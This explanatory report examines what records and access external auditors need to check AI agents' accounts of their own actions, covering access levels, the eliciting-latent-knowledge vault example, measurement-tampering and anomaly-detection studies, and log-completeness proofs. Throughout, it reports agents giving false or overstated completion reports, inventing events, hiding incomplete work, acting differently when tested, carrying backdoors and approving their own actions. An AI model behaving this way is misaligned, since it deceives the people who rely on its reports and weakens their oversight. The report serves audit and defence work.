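# What external auditors need to see to check an AI system's account of its actions and environment

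## What an AI system's self-report claims, and who could check it

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages, to complete a task a person has assigned. Agents also make self-reports, which are statements about their own actions, environment, reasons or internal state, such as "I ran the tests", "the server is isolated" or "I did not use that file". An external auditor is a person or organization, independent of the system's developer and operator, that checks these statements and reaches a conclusion others can rely on. How much an auditor can verify depends mostly on which records and machines they can examine.

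People increasingly read an AI system's report instead of the work itself. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out that the report is often the only account a programmer reads before accepting a change, and the only account available to a later agent that resumes the task. They sampled 435 reports from public coding sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. The figure describes their sample and may not hold for other agents or for private company code.

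### How a report comes about

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, an article by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts. The model is the trained network that produces text. The harness is the instructions and software around the model. In the article's example of an agent that files travel expenses, the harness might include a rule against submitting anything without the user's confirmation. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email, a calendar or the expense system. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach from there.

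The parts work in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool. The harness passes the request on, the tool acts, and the harness adds the tool's output to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a message for the user instead of another request. That closing message usually contains the self-report, and the model generates it in the same way as everything else it writes. The text the model reads at that point normally includes the tool outputs, so the message is often accurate. But no step in the basic loop compares the message with what the tools did.

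Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of an agent that ends its work with "Your flight has been booked". Whether that is true depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The guide calls the final state of the environment the outcome and distinguishes it from the transcript, the stored sequence of the agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool results in one run.

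The model writes the messages and tool requests in a transcript, and the tools write the results. The model also writes the chain of thought, the text it produces while reasoning before it acts or answers. A line reading "all tests passed" is therefore weak evidence if the model wrote it and much better evidence if the test program did. A log, by contrast, is a list of events that a program records as they happen, such as a web server's list of requests. Logs often sit on machines that the agent's developer does not run.

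An agent's message can depart from the record by inventing an event or by overstating what real work achieved. One agent in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) clicked a "Pay" button and then described a dialog confirming the payment, although no such dialog appeared in any tool output. Invention seems to be less common than overstatement, at least in coding. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then corrected or admitted were wrong. Only 13 misstated whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. In 235 cases the agent had overstated what the work achieved, often after real edits and passing tests. The sample leans towards errors that somebody noticed, so the proportions among unnoticed errors could differ.

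An auditor can show that an agent's report is false without showing that the agent meant to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026), a study of false completion reports, defines the failure as a mismatch between the final report and the recorded run, and sets intent aside. This definition is convenient for auditors because they can use records to show a mismatch.

### Actions, environment, reasons

Self-reports fall into three kinds, which differ in where the evidence lies.

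Reports about past actions ("I ran the tests", "I sent the email") describe events that usually leave traces outside the model. For example, someone with access to the mail server can check whether it has a copy of the email.

Reports about the environment, such as "the server is isolated" or "the backup exists", describe the state of machines and files. An agent's only information about that state comes from its instructions and tool outputs, so it can report every tool call accurately and still repeat a false description of the environment. The state can also change after the agent checks it. An auditor who arrives a week later needs to know what state the machine was in during the run, which its current settings may not show.

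Server logs don't record a model's reasons or internal state, so they have nothing to compare directly with reports like "I skipped that file because it was irrelevant" or "I did not know this was a test". The nearest records are the chain of thought and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes text. The chain of thought is an imperfect guide because the model wrote it too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which such explanations left out what had driven the answer.

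Users do not reliably catch false reports. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints from 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 types of failure, including agents misrepresenting their actions. They then questioned 73 experienced users. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

### One sentence taken apart

A coding agent might report, "I ran the full test suite in an isolated sandbox and everything passed." A test suite is a set of small programs that check whether software behaves as intended. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate whatever runs inside it from other systems. The agent's sentence contains four claims, and an auditor needs a different record to check each one.

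| Claim | Record that bears on it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The suite ran | The command and its output in the transcript; the machine's own list of programs started | The company that operates the agent; whoever runs the machine |
| All of it ran | The list of tests in that version of the code, set against the list of tests that ran | The owner of the code; the company that operates the agent |
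| The sandbox was isolated | The sandbox's network and file-access settings during the run; logs of connections in and out | Whoever runs the machine, often a cloud provider |
| Everything passed | The test program's complete output and final status code, with the version of the code it tested | The company that operates the agent; the owner of the code |

The right-hand column follows the division of roles in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The deployer, which operates the system and serves it to users, can generally see all of the agent's outputs and, in principle, its inputs. A tool provider sees only the traffic to and from its own service. The compute provider supplies and maintains the hardware. One company may play several of these roles, and when an agent runs on a programmer's laptop, the user holds much of the evidence. There may also be no record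 of the inputs, because a deployer can decide, to protect its users' privacy, not to store them.

The first claim is the easiest to check. The word "full" is harder to check, because a partial run also produces genuine output. Smyth and colleagues studied a similar problem. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, and counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent through a tool. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agents did not cover every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the reader in its final response by either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

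An auditor can check a claim that a sandbox is "isolated" only once the word is defined. The same researchers ran their agents in what they describe as an isolated container, a common type of sandbox. The container could still reach a short list of internet addresses, which the agent needed to contact the model, log in and use its own software. An agent inside it that reported "I am in an isolated sandbox" would be right if "isolated" means cut off from the general internet, but wrong if it means having no network connection. The auditor has to establish which meaning the reader relied on, then check the container's settings against it.

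A report that everything passed can be wrong even when the agent ran a real check and quoted it correctly. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to the line giving the number of files checked, and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. Another agent reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check from an older version. A third tested a plugin against a mock client (a stand-in for the real program) and told the user the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. An auditor who saw only the last line of the output would have accepted the first report, and one who saw the full output but no version number might well have accepted the second.

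An audit of a single claim can therefore find that the records support the claim, contradict it, or are insufficient to decide it. The third result is common when logs lack detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct what happened from it.

### Four kinds of access

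An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. In practice, the auditor receives an account or a key for the developer's API. The auditor can then ask the agent about the test run, which produces another self-report, or give it a similar task on the auditor's own machine, which produces evidence about a different run.

White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations, or run computations on them. The auditor receives a copy of the weights or, more cautiously, a login to a secured machine that holds them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, uses the term more broadly to include access to training data. It also describes an intermediate gray-box level, where the auditor might see the chain of thought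 or samples of internal logs but not the full weights.

Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how people trained, tested and deployed the system, through code, data, documents and time with staff. Brundage and colleagues list what companies might provide, from system prompts and past test results to board minutes, escalation threads and informal conversations with employees.

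Environment access covers the systems the AI acted on and the records they keep. The auditor receives a login to the machines, or copies of their disks, network logs and mail records. The auditor needs this access to check the word "isolated" in the test-suite sentence, and access to the weights or the chat interface can't replace it.

The categories sometimes overlap. An auditor can receive a network log as an attachment from the company or retrieve it by logging in to the machine that keeps it. The contents may be identical, but in the first case the company chose what to send. Neither black-box nor white-box access includes the transcript of a past run, so an auditor who wants it has to get it from whoever stored it.

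### Audit and evaluation

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises the properties of a system or of the organisation that operates it. Their term "frontier AI auditing" covers both. In the narrower sense that matters for self-reports, an audit checks a stated claim, and an evaluation measures what a system can do or tends to do.

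Evaluations and audits provide different information. The file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues is an evaluation. It shows how often certain models mislead about incomplete reviews under set conditions, but not whether a particular agent told a customer the truth in a particular run. An audit of that run can show this, but not what the agent will do in later runs. Auditors can still use evaluation results as a rough starting estimate of how suspicious to be of a report before they open the records. Evaluations also rely on checks like those in an audit, since researchers who want a rate of false reports must first check individual reports against individual records.

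### Why the developer's own check is not enough

An agent's developer is usually best placed to check the agent's reports, because it has the weights and often the transcripts and the staff who built the harness. But an outsider who reads the result of an internal check has to trust that the developer looked at the right runs, kept complete records, and published what it found.

Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest, because developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a review or sign it off early. Public documents rarely state the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Outside inspectors also bring scepticism that a close-knit team may lack. Anthropic, itself a developer, concedes part of this.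 It writes that companies test how well their agents resist malicious instructions and how reliably the agents flag uncertainty, but that each company uses its own methods and nobody independently verifies the results.

Independence alone does not help much, though. An outside body that can only chat with the system has almost no evidence to check, and the company, which has the evidence, lacks credibility because of its conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

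## What outputs alone cannot settle, and what internal and environment access add

A black-box auditor can question an agent indefinitely about its claim "I deleted the customer file", but the questions help check the claim only if the answers tend to differ depending on whether it is true.

### When two situations look the same

Compare a situation in which the agent's claim is true with one in which it is false. Let o stand for everything the auditor observes, such as the replies to a whole series of questions. T(o) is the probability of observing o if the claim is true, and F(o) is the probability of observing it if the claim is false. A test is any rule for deciding from o whether to raise an alarm, and d(o) is the probability that the rule raises one. Summing over all possible observations gives two rates:

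Rate of correct alarms = Σ F(o) × d(o)

Rate of false alarms = Σ T(o) × d(o)

If both situations produce the same observations with the same probabilities, F(o) equals T(o) for every o, so the two sums match term by term and the rates are equal. A test that raises an alarm for 90% of false claims then also raises one for 90% of true claims. An auditor who believed beforehand that 5% of such claims are false should keep that estimate whether or not the test raises an alarm. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, calls a monitor "blind" when the two rates are equal for every detector it could use.

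If the probabilities differ slightly, a test can do slightly better. The gap between the two rates is at most half the sum of the absolute differences between F(o) and T(o). Better questions increase that sum. If no question can raise it above zero, the auditor needs another source of evidence.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that an auditor sometimes has to call a claim undecidable rather than supported or contradicted. If two possible histories leave the same records but the claim is true in only one of them, a rule that reads only those records must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other, so a rule that never makes either error must return "undecidable". Zhao applies this result to actions missing from an agent's log.

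In the deletion example, what the auditor can learn depends on which session they question the model in. In a new session, the model's context contains nothing from the earlier run unless the harness carries over some memory of it. Without that memory, its replies have the same probabilities whether or not the file is gone, so the test provides no evidence about the deletion, as the derivation implies.

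An auditor who can continue the original session has a better chance of catching a false account. If the agent says it deleted a file but never sent the delete command, the text it has read contains no such command, and a question about the command's output might expose the false claim. But questions can't reveal the error if the agent did send the command and the tool reported success after deleting a file of the same name in another folder. The model has then read exactly what it would have read if the tool had deleted the right file, so its answers have the same probabilities in both cases.

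The argument applies even if the agent is honest. Mahran derives a general version from one assumption, that a system's output depends on its input only through the distinctions the system draws. Self-reports are outputs, so if an isolated server and a connected one return the same tool outputs, the agent will describe both the same way.

The auditor could instead give the agent many similar deletion tasks on a machine the auditor controls, and count how often it reports them correctly. This is useful evidence about the agent's habits, but an agent could report correctly in these tests and incorrectly elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models that behave identically to one another in every test an evaluator runs but differently elsewhere. To show that such behaviour is possible, the paper describes fine-tuning a small Llama model to comply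 when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. The model behaved differently when prompts conveyed the same intent without those signs. Behavioural tests can still find real failures and describe behaviour under the tested conditions, but they can't by themselves show that the behaviour continues outside those conditions.

More evidence is useful only if it distinguishes between situations that look the same in the existing evidence. Mahran proves this for any set of monitors. For example, if an auditor needs to know whether a file exists, a listing of the folder it should be in helps because the listing will differ depending on whether the file is there, whereas a second copy of a log the auditor already has adds no information.

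### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out which techniques each kind of access allows. With black-box access, auditors can run test sets and search for inputs that make the system fail, by hand or automatically. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model samples its words.

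White-box access lets auditors use several stronger techniques. They can search for failures efficiently using gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. They can alter the activations directly or train the model further (fine-tuning) to see whether hidden abilities emerge. They can also use interpretability tools to work out what the activations represent. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any of these computations through the developer's interface but cannot copy the weights.

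Outside-the-box access helps auditors choose tests and trace a problem to a decision somebody made. White-box access cannot replace it because the weights do not show how a developer collected its data or what the developer found in its own tests.

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why they consider black-box access insufficient. The one about explanations bears most directly on self-reports. The explanations a model gives on request, like its chain of thought, are often a poor guide to what drove its answer. Methods that infer a model's reasons by changing its inputs and observing its outputs also often fail to identify the real causes. So if an agent reports that it skipped a file because the file was irrelevant, an auditor can't verify that reason by asking the agent to explain again.

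Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. Casper and colleagues give the example of filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which an outsider cannot tell apart from the model. This matters more for agents, which have more parts. If an agent falsely reports "file deleted", the message alone doesn't show whether the error started with the model, with a tool that wrongly returned "success", or with harness code that removed a warning before the model could read it.

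Third, the results depend on which queries the auditor chooses. A developer who knows the test can also change the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An agent's accurate reports in an announced test are therefore weaker evidence about its reports to customers than accurate reports in an unannounced test.

Casper and colleagues' other two reasons matter less when the claim concerns one past run. The first is that a language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. Backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off, are a standard example. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box methods missed a planted loyalty until the auditors learned whom the model favoured. This is a serious obstacle to finding dangerous capabilities,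 but an auditor checking a deletion has only one run to examine. Untested inputs do matter if the agent makes a sweeping claim, such as "I never send data outside the company". The second reason is that black-box tests give developers little guidance on how to fix a flaw, which doesn't affect whether a report is true.

Most of the white-box techniques in the paper are also used to search for dangerous capabilities. Fine-tuning on a few examples, for instance, can bring back abilities that a developer tried to remove. This is relevant to self-reports mainly when an agent makes a claim about its own limits, such as "I cannot write that kind of program". Mahran shows that a suitable behavioural test will expose an agent that claims to distinguish two inputs it processes as the same. But no behavioural test will refute an agent's false claim that it doesn't distinguish them, because the agent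 can behave exactly like a system that doesn't.

Interpretability can help with claims about internal state. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's views. An auditor with only the outputs can collect cases in which the model treated conservative and liberal users alike. An auditor with access to the activations could train a classifier on them to tell which kind of user the model is answering. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers, but it isn't proof, because a classifier can miss information that is there. According to Mahran, a failed search proves absence only if the tool preserves every distinction in the representation it reads.

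Casper and colleagues include no separate category for access to the systems an AI acted on. They list deployment details under outside-the-box access, but discuss them mainly as a way to assess effects on society. An auditor checking an AI's claim that it deleted something also needs environment access.

### What a model knows and what a person would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why it is difficult for an auditor to read the truth from an agent's internal state instead of relying on its message, even with full access to the model.

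In one thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical devices. The system contains a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the system carries out plans that they would rate highly. Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so people have to judge them by the predicted footage.

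The camera can mislead the people watching. Footage of a safe diamond may look identical to footage from a vault where the diamond is gone and the camera no longer shows the room as it is. The viewers are in the position of a black-box auditor. The predictor has more information, because to predict misleading footage correctly, it must somehow take into account that the camera has become unreliable. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge, and the problem is how to train the system to report it.

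More cameras would help, and the report recommends having many independent sensors, but it argues against relying on them. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat all the sensors at once, and the report describes it as dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

They consider adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple cases where they are confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. Two very different reporters could result from this training:

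- A direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the vault and puts it into terms a person understands.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases, people reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same correct answers. When the footage fools people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. Since they behave identically on the training data, training on correct answers alone could produce either one. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies their mistakes.

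The same difficulty affects anyone who tests an agent's honesty with questions they can already answer, because both kinds of reporter would pass. An agent's good record on claims auditors can check is therefore weak evidence for its claims about things they cannot check.

This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues look for a training method for which they can find no counterexample, and they make the simplifying assumption that both the predictor and the people reason with a network of linked probabilities. They do not show that training a real system produces a human simulator, and they say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce.

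### Looking for false measurements inside the model

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned a version of the vault problem into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They use "measurement tampering" to mean an AI system interfering with several measurements so that a bad outcome looks good. They built four text datasets in which each example has a set of yes-or-no measurements and a true answer.

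Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes all indicate success even though the outcome did not occur. Roger and colleagues call these cases fake positives and the genuine successes real positives. A detection method starts with a model that can predict the measurements, and must learn to separate real from fake positives without access to the true outcomes for the untrusted examples.

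One dataset consists of short computer programs about a diamond in a vault, with 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. Fake positives make up 10% of the untrusted examples. Another dataset contains stories in which an AI system has to reach a profit target and an auditor checks the company's money in three ways.

The researchers scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did not reach the best achievable performance. The researchers also constructed the mismatches themselves, so the experiment did not test detection on a system that had learned to tamper during training.

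Related research has continued under the broader heading of mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produced through an unusual internal process. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to a model's weights and record how its error on each example rises and falls. If the error on a new example moves together with the errors on trusted examples, the model is probably processing them in similar ways. If it doesn't, the method flags the new example.

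The method scored at least 0.98 across the language-model backdoors that Keenan and colleagues tested, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, applied here to ranking anomalous examples against normal ones. They avoided reading the activations directly because an adversary can make harmful behaviour produce normal-looking activations. Their main tests used planted backdoors, so the scores do not show that the method would solve the 2023 datasets. An auditor would also need a set of trusted examples. Even "normal" processing can lead to a false report, for instance when a tool returns a wrong result.

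Internal signals don't always beat a careful reading of the text. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares how well the two detect failed agent runs when calibrated on runs known to have succeeded. The internal signal scored 0.842 and the text signal 0.857, on the same scale as before. When 30% of the calibration runs were actually failures, the internal signal scored 0.849 and the text signal fell to 0.753. The paper attributes this to the internal method's use of individual steps, most of which look normal even in a failed run. The set of known successes contained only 21 runs, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But auditors often can't be sure which past runs succeeded, and in that case the internal signal could be a useful addition.

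### Internal state compared with surroundings

A model's internal state can contain information that its reports leave out. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the replies of 19 models while the models were writing them. In every model, surprisal rose after the change, meaning that the model assigned lower probabilities to the words that appeared. Yet almost none of the models could report what had happened, and when one did mention the anomaly, it gave an innocent cause such as a typo or a joke. The interference was detectable in the word probabilities, a form of grey-box information, but anyone who relied on the models' own accounts would have missed it.

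But internal access shows only what the model represents, and that representation can be wrong. The table compares four possible histories for the deleted-file example. In all four, the transcript is genuine and the auditor inspects the right folder before anyone changes it.

| What happened | New chat session | Transcript | Activations during the run | Folder afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the file | No trace | Delete command, result "success" | Those that follow from reading "success" | File absent |
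| The tool returned "success" but deleted a file elsewhere | No trace | Delete command, result "success" | Those that follow from reading "success" | File present |
| The agent never sent the command | No trace | No delete command | May show that the model represented the task as unfinished | File present |
| The agent never sent the command, and a scheduled clean-up removed the file | No trace | No delete command | May show that the model represented the task as unfinished | File absent |

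When the tool deletes the wrong file, the model processes the same text as it would if the tool had deleted the right one, so its activations are the same too. Even a perfect interpretability tool could only show that the model represented the intended file as deleted. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the agent reported in good faith, but the claim would still be false. The same limit applies to the direct translator in the vault example, because it reports what the predictor has worked out, and the predictor can be wrong.

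The folder alone shows whether the file is still there, but not what the agent did. If the file is there, the auditor knows that the agent's claim is false, but not whether the agent invented it or a tool misled the agent. If the file is absent, the claim may still be false, because the clean-up program could have removed the file. With both the transcript and the folder, the auditor can distinguish all four histories. Action records cannot settle a claim such as "I thought I had deleted it", though activations could help. Zhao likewise treats intent as out of reach even when every record is present.

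Comparing sources also limits how far an agent can mislead an auditor. Mahran considers an agent that fully controls one source, such as its written reasoning, and an auditor who checks that source against all the others. As long as the agent does not disturb the other sources, it can hide only differences that all of them miss. An auditor therefore gains an independent source from a log that the agent cannot write to, or from the agent's activations to the extent that it cannot shape them, but not from asking the agent to explain itself in the same stream of text.

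### The case for black-box audits

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the system under review. Auditors can choose new inputs, repeat their queries easily and use the same methods on any kind of model. They observe the behaviour that users would get, and black-box access carries fewer risks for the developer than deeper access does.

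Black-box methods can also be effective. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) tests for contamination, which means that a model has trained on the material later used to test it. With few queries, its method rivalled several that need full access. But according to the paper, black-box evidence alone can't prove that a developer trained on specific data. Black-box auditors also depend on the features a provider chooses to offer. This method needs one that lets the user write the start of the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn it from newer models.

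Much of the case for black-box audits applies poorly to a system's self-reports about past events, because repeating a query does not examine the original run. Black-box results can also overstate a system's general reliability. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which examines AI tools for lawyers, points out that an evaluator can confirm only failures that are visible in the output, so the measured failure rate is a lower bound on the real one.

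Casper and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access could expose a developer's secrets, but argue that safeguards can reduce the risk to about the level that companies already accept with their own employees. Auditors could run computations through a restricted interface or work on site, under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. How to design the interfaces remains an open research problem, partly because some internal quantities would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues say that deeper access is necessary for a rigorous audit but doesn't guarantee one, and that audit reports should state what access the auditors had.

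The objection about secrets is even weaker when the claim is about an action. To check whether the agent deleted the customer file, an auditor needs the transcript, a listing of the folder and perhaps the machine's record of deletions. None of these exposes the model's weights, though they may well expose the customer's data.

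## Which records would settle a claim about an agent's actions

An auditor can check a claim about a single deletion by looking in one folder, but many claims cover a whole series of actions. A company might say that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm, or an agent might report that it ran the tests before each change it saved. One exception makes such a claim false, and it may be an action that nobody recorded. Zhao sets out a method for deciding in advance which records would settle such a claim. The method deals mainly with companies' claims about their agents, but it also fits agents' own reports.

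### Fixing the claim before reading the records

In Zhao's definition, a claim is auditable once the parties have specified four things:

- the policy that the actions must meet, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

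An auditor can tell without opening a log that a claim such as "our agent is safe" does not meet this definition. Zhao adapted the definition from assurance work, where practitioners ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept an engagement. Agreeing on the terms first also stops a company from excluding an awkward email from the scope after it turns up in the records.

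For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, the decision rule has three outcomes:

- Contradicted: the required records establish that at least one authenticated action in scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy.
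- Undecidable: neither of the above holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

A single unapproved email contradicts the claim that a person approves every email the agent sends. Records of approved emails support the claim only if the agent could not have sent an email without leaving a record.

To check an agent's report that it "ran the full test suite before every change this week", an auditor would need the repository's history as well as the records needed to check a single test run. The history lists the week's changes, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

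### One email claim, five states of the evidence

Zhao illustrates the method with a made-up teaching example, in which no agent ran. A firm's agent can read one folder, summarize its contents and email documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao turns this into a claim an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

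P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, and grants the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

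Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes one, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. Every external email must pass through the gateway, which computes the hash of each attachment itself.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which shows that the agent may email any address and that someone has set up an approval step. The configuration doesn't record any emails, and all three logs are missing, so the auditor can't determine whether the March claim is true.

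In state B, the auditor has all three logs for email tx-19. The server recorded a user approving a grant for its recipient and attachment, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. The agent's log names the same grant. This email met the policy, but the auditor still can't decide the March claim until they have matched every other delivery in the same way.

State C concerns tx-23, an email to a press address. The gateway recorded its delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's chat window under a user's name, but no grant. The server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. These records contradict the March claim. If the server's log had gaps, the claim would be undecidable.

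State D has such a gap. For tx-31, the agent's log names no grant and lacks the identifier that links entries across the three logs. The server's log for that hour disappeared during a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so the verdict for this email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log separately, as a fault in record-keeping.

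Suppose an agent's log has a valid signature and passes every check for later changes. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the email gateway's log shows four from the agent's account, and the server has no permission grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent that email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. An auditor can't reach a verdict on the fourth email until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, shows who sent it.

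### The model behind the three conditions

Zhao argues that agents add three conditions to ordinary audit practice: an independent record must cover the actions, the authorization must apply to each action's details, and the auditor must check completeness separately from integrity. Auditors already apply similar tests to company accounts, but these tests are harder to meet with agents because an agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log, and the agent often records its own approvals.

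Zhao proves that an auditor can't reach "supported" without these conditions. The proof assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it did not take. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. Finally, it assumes that an approval recorded under a signed-in account comes from the account's holder.

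Each of the three proofs starts from a history in which the claim is true, then changes that history to make the claim false while leaving every record the auditor reads unchanged. Because the records are identical, a rule based on them must give the same answer in both histories, and either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them. A rule that never makes a wrong finding must therefore answer "undecidable" in both.

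### Coverage by an independent record

Suppose the agent sent emails a and b, both with valid grants, and the auditor reads only the agent's log. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent email c without a grant and left it out, so it can't support the claim that every email sent had a valid grant. The same problem arises whenever an extra violation could have happened without changing any independent record.

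The gateway's log removes this difficulty because c would appear in it. The auditor can trace the agent's entries to the gateway's log to check whether the recorded emails went out, and trace the gateway's deliveries back to the agent's log to check whether any entries are missing. Only the second check can find State E, which is a failure of coverage. The gateway's entry would still show only that c went out, so the auditor would need the complete log of grants to conclude that nobody had authorized it.

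Agent software rarely keeps such a record by default. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building and running agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept a log that the same software wrote. A second model, from another company, also found no record that an outsider could check independently.

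Public documentation shows a similar imbalance. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly showed records for monitoring the agent, but only 4 clearly described a check independent of the agent. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail rather than a representative sample, and some systems may have controls that their makers don't describe.

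An auditor needs an independent record to support a verdict, but that record may not be enough. For example, a mail gateway will not record a document that the agent uploads to a website. Zhao notes that a sufficient record would require something stronger, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

### Authorization for these exact arguments

An action's arguments are the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient and attachment. P-7 requires a person to approve these details, so a general approval to send email does not meet it. Suppose the server's log shows that a user approved "send email" but doesn't show the recipient. The log would be the same whether the user had approved a message to the firm's lawyer or one to a journalist. Zhao's proof uses the same reasoning. If the independent records do not show the required approval for an action, the same records could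 exist even if nobody had given that approval.

In state C, the chat window's confirmation fails this condition because the agent's own interface wrote it. Zhao cites AIMS, a draft standard for agents' identities and permissions, which states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient, so a company could log every field on the list and still leave P-7 undecidable.

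Another draft, *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), would tie the approval more closely to the action. Before the action runs, the software would create a signed record of the decision to allow it and cryptographically bind that record to the exact request the agent sends. The draft is a proposal within the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, and is not yet a standard.

An approval recorded under a user's account may not have come from that user. An agent operating a browser where the user is already signed in might press the approval button itself. The server would record an approval by the user, and an auditor relying on that record could wrongly find the claim supported. To rule this out, the auditor would need to know whether the agent could reach the approval page.

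### Integrity is not completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the software wrote them, and it is complete if it contains every relevant event. Companies often protect integrity with a signature, which authenticates the entries, and a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before so that later edits can be detected. Neither method detects an event that the software never recorded. Zhao's third proof shows that the log still passes every check in that case, even if an outside party holds a copy of the chain's latest value.

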